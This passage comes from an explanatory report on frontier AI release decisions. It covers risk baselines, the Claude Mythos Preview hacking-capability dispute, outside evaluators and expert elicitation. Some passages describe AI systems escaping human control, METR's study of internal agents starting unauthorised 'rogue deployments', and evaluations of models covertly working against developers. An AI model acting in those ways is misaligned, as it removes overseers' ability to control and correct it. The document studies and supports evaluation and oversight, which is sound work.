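The size of a marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Kapoor and colleagues add hypothetical baselines. For instance, a developer planning an open-weight release might compare its risk with that of offering the same model on the developer's own servers, but would then have to check how well the safeguards on those servers work.

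By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to a model's risk relative to other companies' models. In practice, a company could weaken its safeguards after a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the competitor had done this and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case.

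A company might justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model with weaker ones. This reasoning is plausible, since a terrorist whom one company turns away can go to another. But the company has to know that the competitor's model is as dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies find it hard to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret for good security reasons, which makes them look weaker than they are.

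Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under three conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful. Attackers must know that the more dangerous model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition is the least likely because models have different strengths.

A competitor's recklessness is an even weaker excuse for releasing a model that could cause accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts a new set of users at risk. Likewise, if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, releasing another like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one will escape.

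### When the baseline keeps rising

If every developer compares its model with what is already available, total risk can grow a great deal through steps that each look harmless. The second reviewer's baseline of 4.8 per cent could have arisen this way. Suppose an actor's chance of success was once 1 per cent, nineteen releases have each raised it by 0.2 percentage points, and the model under review would do the same. With ten actors and no effective safeguards, each release adds 0.02 expected successes a year, or one in 50 years. Together the twenty releases raise the expected number fivefold, from 0.1 a year to 0.5, but each reviewer considered only one small increase and had no reason to stop it.

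Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and note that the Frontier Model Forum has also warned of "risk creep". They compare it to a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without his mine, but some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

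The reply is that refusing to release the twentieth model won't undo the first nineteen releases. An attacker who can't get the new model will use an existing one and do nearly as well, while everyone else loses any benefits the new one would have brought. If the 4.8 per cent figure is right, this argument is hard to rebut for a single developer's release decision. But the developers of the earlier models could have said the same, so it doesn't justify making the current baseline a rule for the whole industry.

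Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by using two baselines. The first is what an actor can already obtain on the day of release, which shows how much the release decision changes. The second is what an actor could obtain on a fixed past date, which shows the total change since then. OpenAI already uses a fixed date, about 2021, to decide whether a harm is new enough to track. The second baseline is most useful to a regulator or anyone else with authority over several companies, because a single developer can do little about the total change.

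Other industries also measure risk against a baseline. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the rule gets stricter as the technology gets safer. The AI companies' clauses, by contrast, can let the least careful developer loosen the rule for the others.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

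In 2026 the choice of baseline became a public dispute. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and said it would not release it generally. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations, about 50 by one count, with up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software. This would give defenders a head start. In the terms of the 2024 framework, Anthropic was trying to preserve the assumption that defenders have better access to the best tools.

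Security researchers distinguish between finding a flaw and building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that exploit building worried them most and was a main reason for the model's restricted release. They report results on two new academic benchmarks, both based on flaws that software makers have already fixed. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target process in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard set-up, although one did twice with its own proprietary tools. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within a two-hour limit, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded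 on 15.

These results are strong but have some limitations. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their benchmark. The main ExploitGym trials ran with some standard protections switched off. Both benchmarks also give the model a known flaw, so they measure what it can do after someone has found one.

Outsiders had less evidence to judge by when Anthropic announced the restriction. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, described that evidence as a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but not how often the model raised a false alarm. Schneier and Lie added that the model is probably weaker on hospital devices and industrial controls, because its training included less of that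 software, but that an attacker who knows the equipment well could supply the missing knowledge. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to one company deciding whose systems get protected first.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for the restriction. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models*, the Financial Times reported that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve more customers. If so, the restriction is weaker evidence of how dangerous Anthropic believed the model to be.

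### Whether cheaper models could do the same

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws and so has a stake in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models found the flaw Anthropic had showcased, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. One of the models costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

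Results varied much more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One small model analysed the whole problem correctly, and another analysed part of it. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure. Fort concluded that there is no stable ranking of models for security work, and that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

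Critics objected that Fort had already done the hardest part by selecting the code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort concedes much of this. His prompts sometimes included hints, and he calls the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he replies that a well-designed system narrows the search before calling the model, so an attacker or defender wouldn't have to. AISLE has since said, in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API*, that a model with 4.7 billion parameters finds the same showcase flaw if it has the right supporting software.

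A more damaging objection came after Fort published, when a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran a proper test in which six models examined the repaired code three times each. Twelve of the 18 answers were false alarms, and only one model was right every time. A tool that reports a flaw in almost anything will score perfectly on code that contains one, so the eight out of eight result is weaker evidence than it seems.

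A second security company, Vidoc, tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples with larger models that were already available to customers. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. This supports a fairly high baseline for finding flaws with existing models, at least for someone who picks the right model and knows roughly where to look. But neither company built and ran working attacks. The models AISLE tested could discuss how someone might exploit a flaw, and Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may have a real advantage in actually exploiting one. He considers this less important because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws. However, Anthropic was deciding whether to restrict the model because of what attackers might do, and attackers need exploits.

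### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

AISI, the British government institute, tested the model independently and published the results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

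AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching and none of the usual defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A misuse estimate therefore needs a separate p₁ for each kind of target. A reviewer can apply AISI's result almost directly to a village clinic but has to guess p₁ for a large bank.

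The result soon went out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

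Part of the public argument arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Some of them were looking at scores from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing had the stronger one. Before reviewers argue over a score, they should check that it comes from the version the developer intends to release.

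### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions and reaches a different answer for each.

Epoch found a clear advance in exploitation. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The two intervals overlap, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests, one of which Anthropic created. But the results on ExploitBench and in AISI's simulations point in the same direction, and it would be hard to explain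 all of this as marketing.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. The increase may reflect a much better tool, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter than in finding flaws. This can still make a practical difference, because people have to check every report.

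AISLE and Anthropic can each be partly right, because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate abilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing tools find a usable flaw in 80 per cent of targets and turn 2 per cent of those flaws into a working attack, so they succeed against 1.6 per cent of targets. A new model finds a usable flaw in 90 per cent and turns 40 per cent of those into a working attack, so it succeeds against 36 per cent. A tester who measured only how often flaws were found would report a small improvement, although the chance of a successful attack had risen more than twentyfold.

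A lead of seven months also roughly indicates how long a restriction can help. Once comparable models are easy to get, an attacker no longer needs the restricted one, and most of the marginal risk of releasing it disappears. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a little over seven months after the Mythos announcement. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra had beaten AISI's Zero Energy network. The risk a release adds now depends less on whether other models have the skill than on whether attackers can get past those models' safeguards.

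### What the curl scans showed

The sceptics' favourite example was curl, a free program that transfers data and runs on more than 30 billion devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos scan of the code that listed five security flaws. His team spent a few hours checking them and confirmed one, of low severity, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. (Epoch counts all four as false alarms.) Stenberg praised the full report, which described about twenty bugs clearly and with barely any mistakes. But he saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced than earlier tools, and he called the hype "primarily marketing".

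Mythos's finding of only one low-severity flaw in curl has at least two possible explanations. Mythos may add little to existing tools, or there may have been hardly anything left to find, since curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and its developers had already used several AI tools on it. Stenberg said that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Epoch leaned towards the second explanation, saying that earlier tools had apparently found everything Mythos would otherwise have found.

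Later evidence suggests that curl was not nearly clean. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the project next fixed 18 more flaws, 4 of medium and 14 of low severity, which a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. AISLE's system found six of them. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) later announced an early release for October because one of the 22 flaws was "rather significant", and Stenberg (2026) has counted 81 confirmed flaws in curl so far this year. In curl, at least, the May scan missed flaws that other searchers could find, which supports Stenberg's view that Mythos was not far ahead of the existing tools.

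Anthropic's scanner for open-source software then did better. On 5 November it reported 45 flaws in curl, and Stenberg says 41 of them were real problems. He doesn't say which model the scanner uses, so the improvement could come from a new model, better supporting software or a longer search. The scanner rated 44 of the flaws as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg called them trivial because they were mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme. In a misuse estimate, such flaws would raise an attacker's chance of finding something but add little to the expected harm. SecurityWeek notes that there are no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a curl flaw in a real attack.

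None of these scans compared tools under equal conditions. The searchers worked at different times, on code that others had already improved, and probably with very different budgets. A reviewer who wants to know how much a new model adds could ask for a direct comparison, in which the new model and the best available tools get the same code, the same budget and no hints. The code should include some that has been repaired, to measure false alarms, and people who don't know which tool wrote which report should judge the findings. Exploitation needs a separate trial, preferably on a network with defenders. If the developer is widening access in steps, it should repeat the comparison before each step, because the tools available to everyone else will have improved.

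## Choosing the reviewers and setting their terms

A comparison between a new model and older tools is only as credible as the people who run it. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, Anthropic was promoting its own model, AISLE had a security system to sell, and each reported results that suited it. An organiser can reduce the effect of such interests by choosing reviewers whose interests differ. The reviewers also need enough access to find faults and the right to tell others about them.

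### The review board proposed in 2022

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, May 2022) proposed a review board for foundation models, the large models that other people adapt to many uses. The paper objected to each developer setting its release policy alone. At the time, Meta was releasing models fairly openly, while Google had published only papers about its largest ones.

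The proposal concerned access for outside researchers, not release to the public. It had five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the aims of a study, the access it needs, and how she would manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and may question her.
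4. The board's chairs recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it.
5. The developer decides. It may depart from the recommendation, but the wider community can see that it has done so.

Shared norms would emerge from many such decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and kind of access.

Liang and colleagues set three tests for the board's membership. The board should be knowledgeable about both the technology and its social effects. It should represent academia, industry and civil society, as well as different institutions and demographic groups. It should also be legitimate, which means that developers must not dominate it. The proposal still gives developers seats, because a board without them might achieve little and lose touch with reality. The tests can conflict, since many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that make them,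 but the board as a whole can pass all three even if no single member does.

Making a developer's departures from the board's recommendations visible puts some pressure on the developer without giving the board a veto. The pressure depends on how much the public sees. The proposal let the board decide whether to publish its reviews, with openness as the default. The outside reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged in late 2026 also leave the final decision with the developer. But each company chose its own evaluators and agreed different terms with them, so these reviews produce no joint recommendation that the public could compare with the decision.

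### Five forms of outside review

OpenAI describes three forms of external testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025): outside organisations run their own tests, reviewers check the company's methods, and subject experts probe the model. Governments also test some models, and in autumn 2026 companies began letting evaluators work inside their organisations. The first three rows of the table describe OpenAI's practice.

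| Form | What reviewers see | What they may publish | Who pays | Disagreements it can bring out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The model before release, sometimes with safeguards off or with its written reasoning | What OpenAI approves | OpenAI offers money or free use of models, which some decline | What the model can do and whether the safeguards hold |
| Methodology review | OpenAI's methods, test records and results | What OpenAI approves | The same | Whether the tests support the conclusion |
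| Probing by subject experts | Sometimes a version that answers any request | OpenAI reports their scores with the model's release | The same | Whether the model's help would matter in practice |
| Government testing | The model, under a voluntary agreement | What the government chooses | The government | What the model can do, especially where the evidence is secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records, internal tests, unreleased models and some staff | Their own reports, with redactions | The company or the evaluator's own funders | Whether the company's practice matches its claims, if the scope includes this |

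Subject experts can assess exploitability more directly than a benchmark can. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own end-to-end biological scenarios on a model that refused nothing. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores deserve some caution, because specialists may have forgotten which steps stop a beginner.

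A methodology review suits work that few outsiders could repeat, such as OpenAI's attempt to train its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible. Such a review can reveal a badly designed test, but reviewers depend on the developer's records and may not notice what is missing from them.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts, just 7.9 per cent of them from industry, about four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 63 to 83 per cent said the same of outside assessment of a company's testing. But the survey's premise was that the law would require these measures and that competent regulators would oversee them. Current reviews are mostly voluntary, so the survey is only weak evidence that they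 work.

### Publication rights and money

OpenAI requires outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it must approve what they publish. It says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. But the contract excerpts it has released require written approval without limiting the grounds for refusal. Under one of them, results from a version that was never released to the public stay confidential even after the model's release, for two years or as long as they count as a trade secret. Versions with their safeguards turned off are rarely released, so testers may need permission to publish their most informative results. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, have both published reports after OpenAI's review.

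OpenAI says its payments to reviewers never depend on their findings, but a reviewer who hopes for another contract may still soften criticism. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, although companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment makes an evaluator less dependent on a company, but the company can still deny it access next time.

### The US executive order on testing

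OpenAI has voluntary agreements with government testers in the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the UK, AISI, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. On 2 June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* added a separate process for cyber risks. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

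The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days, counted back from release to partners, not to the public. The process would not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology, because the test for coverage concerns hacking.

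The White House had finalised the framework by the beginning of August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI said it had submitted Astra and found the process productive, but outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet.

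Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government early notice of capabilities it might want to use or defend against. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review such models but wants it to publish the thresholds. She points to export controls on encryption, which for decades set public limits on key length while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. This is a good answer to most of the case for secrecy, although hacking skill is harder to express in one number than key length, and developers could train a model to score just below a published limit.

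Participation may also not be fully voluntary. De Mooy notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were working on the framework. A company that has seen this happen may hesitate to decline an invitation.

### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published the results of a broader exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked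 the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

The exercise examined companies rather than a particular release. A release review can still use the findings, because testing the finished model won't show whether the company would notice misbehaviour among its own agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then chose which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. No company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response.

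METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could have left at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have said so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good working relations influenced these choices. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report would do little to help a buyer decide which of the four companies to trust.

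### Embedded evaluators

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge, under which the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report anything that goes wrong, and help judge whether its models and training methods are aligned. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September executives from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

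Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for having reviewers work inside a company. Outsiders often used to test only the final version, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now does this work for OpenAI, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument.

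Anthropic and OpenAI had both named reviewers by December 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive access, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture would also act as evaluators. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these arrangements vary a great deal.

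| Company and evaluator | Task | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Assess risks | Employee-like access; METR will publish the results |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Examine how Anthropic trains and deploys models | Anthropic pays; the two companies have other joint business |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
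| OpenAI, METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results on models that stay internal |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

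Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the team and choose which staff they meet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, the messaging service its employees use. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

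Apollo's publication terms are better than those in OpenAI's older contract excerpts. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

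A right to interview employees is of little use if employees are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

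Anthropic's arrangements have also drawn criticism. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Gyges also objects to METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

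Access is also of limited use without time. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Who is usually absent

Almost everyone in these arrangements works for a developer, an evaluation organisation or a security agency. The people who would suffer any harm from a release seldom take part. De Mooy warns that the American process could become permanent without input from researchers, civil society or the public.

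Voluntary guidance is little more demanding. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, separates minimum from recommended practices. For specialised models, the minimum includes a channel for user feedback, but consulting affected users before release and seeking the views of people who don't use the model but are affected by it are only recommended.

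Most countries are also absent from these reviews. OpenAI names American and British institutes as its government partners, but a model that makes hacking easier also endangers a hospital in Nairobi. The American order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't provide for hospitals abroad, which may have less money to protect themselves.

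These people could improve the estimates as well as make the process fairer. Someone who runs the computers at a small clinic knows how long the clinic takes to install a security update, which affects an attacker's chance of success. A community group may know of a scam that no benchmark includes. They can share this knowledge without seeing the model's dangerous answers.

### Simulated stakeholders

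Consulting real people is slow, and one shortcut is to ask a language model what they would say. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Sees the Risk?* for three systems, none of them a frontier model up for release: a medical diagnosis assistant, an autonomous vehicle and a fraud detector. GPT-4o generated nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and relatives. A second tool, which also uses language models, then predicted which risks mattered to each stakeholder, based on a standard list of AI risks.

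The researchers worded each case in six ways. They kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared in every wording that had produced any risks. They counted a conflict when one stakeholder had a risk and another didn't. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. Their system also gives a reason for each judgement, so a user can see, for example, that human oversight reassures one stakeholder but not another.

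The conflict figures are hard to interpret because the method can report a conflict between stakeholders whose views are identical. Suppose the tool lists a risk in nine out of ten wordings, whichever stakeholder the prompt names, and the misses are random. For any one stakeholder, the risk has about a 53 per cent chance of being listed under all six wordings and therefore kept. Across nine stakeholders, it will almost certainly be kept for some and dropped for others, which the method would report as a conflict. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations, and suggest adding feedback from real people.

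Even a perfectly accurate simulation could not give consent. A patient who consents to a risk could have refused, asked for something in return, or changed her mind when the facts changed. A developer that simulates her has only predicted her answer and would still have to ask her. A simulation also does not make the review legitimate, because the developer writes the prompts and can run them again if it dislikes the result, while the people concerned cannot object. An organiser can reasonably use simulated stakeholders to draw up questions or to notice a group that nobody has invited, and then ask the real people.

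### Breadth, expertise, secrecy and speed

A broad panel will notice more kinds of harm, but most of its members won't be able to judge a virology test. A larger panel is also more likely to leak. If each reviewer independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing something dangerous, a group of six would have about a 6 per cent chance of a leak and a group of 40 would have about a 33 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and careful selection would lower the risk. Larger panels are also harder to schedule, and there may be little time. SecureBio's whole review of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks.

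Most of these difficulties disappear if the reviewers divide the work. A small group with the right skills and security checks can examine the model and its dangerous outputs. A broader panel can use a summary without operational details to consider which harms count, who would bear them and how much risk is tolerable. The panel can do much of this work before the model exists, because the answers don't depend on its test scores. When the results arrive, the panel needs days instead of months to consider what has changed.

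The technical group would control what the panel learns, so at least one person the panel trusts should see the full evidence and check that the summary is fair. If the release can't wait for the panel to finish, the developer can begin by releasing the model to vetted partners. An open-weight release should wait until the panel has finished.

### Terms to fix before the review starts

Reviewers have most bargaining power before they agree to take part, when the developer still wants their names on the review. The agreement should settle the following points:

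1. **Subject.** Name the release decision, the version of the model, its safeguards and the form of release. If any of these changes, the reviewers may reopen their findings.
2. **Selection.** Let someone outside the developer appoint the reviewers. The developer may object on stated grounds, such as a security risk.
3. **Access.** List the models, records and tools. Reviewers may speak privately to any employee who is willing, and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for it.
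4. **Time.** Set a minimum number of working days, counted from the day the reviewers get full access, so that a late start delays the deadline.
5. **Money and ties.** Fix the fee in advance and pay it even if the review ends early. Publish it, along with shareholdings, other business and close personal ties.
6. **Publication.** The reviewers write their own report. The developer has ten working days to request redactions for security, trade secrets or privacy, but not because a finding is embarrassing. The reviewers mark each cut and explain how it affects their conclusions.
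7. **Withdrawal.** If either side ends the review early, both may say so publicly.
8. **Disputes.** Name an outsider who can see the confidential material and settle arguments over access or redactions within a few days.
9. **Reply.** The developer answers the reviewers' advice in writing before the release and discloses any departure from it.

A developer may have a good reason to refuse one of these terms. For instance, a small company might be unable to spare staff for interviews. The reviewers should then be free to state in their report what the developer refused and why.

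## Collecting and combining the reviewers' estimates

In expert elicitation, the organiser collects each reviewer's estimate in private, after the reviewers have seen the evidence and before they discuss it as a group. This keeps early speakers from influencing later ones, a known problem when reviewers are asked around a table. If an eminent virologist speaks first and calls the risk negligible, a younger colleague who had 5 per cent in mind may say 1 per cent, and nobody will learn that she disagreed.

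### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its classic form, the participants never meet. They answer anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and they answer again, seldom more than two or three times. *BARD* (2020), which describes a newer group technique, credits Delphi with reducing the influence of powerful or dogmatic members.

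The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant that keeps the private estimates but adds a conversation between two rounds. In a release review it could work like this:

1. The organiser writes a question that everyone will read the same way. "Could this model help hackers?" is too vague. A better question is: "Of 100 computing graduates with no hacking experience who each try for a month, how many would break into a ten-person clinic's network using this model with its safeguards on?" Each factor in the misuse estimate needs its own question.
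2. Each reviewer privately gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. She also writes down her reasons.
3. The facilitator shows everyone all the estimates and reasons, with code names in place of real ones.
4. The group discusses the differences. The facilitator asks what would have to be true for the highest and lowest estimates to be right, and checks whether people understood the question differently.
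5. Each reviewer privately gives a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
6. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

Reviewers differ in how confident they are in their ranges, so the facilitator converts the ranges to a common confidence level, often 80 per cent. Suppose a reviewer's best guess is 4 graduates, her range is 2 to 8, and she is 60 per cent sure of it. The facilitator multiplies the distance from 4 to each end by 80/60, which widens the range to about 1.3 to 9.3. She sees the new range before the second round and can correct it if it doesn't match what she believes.

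The reviewers don't have to agree at the end. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biology, sought agreement only on what the terms meant and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to prevent peer pressure. Anonymity is harder to preserve in a panel of six, where the others may recognise the only virologist by her vocabulary. The organiser can at least keep the developer's managers from seeing which of their employees gave which number.

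### How accurate the estimates are

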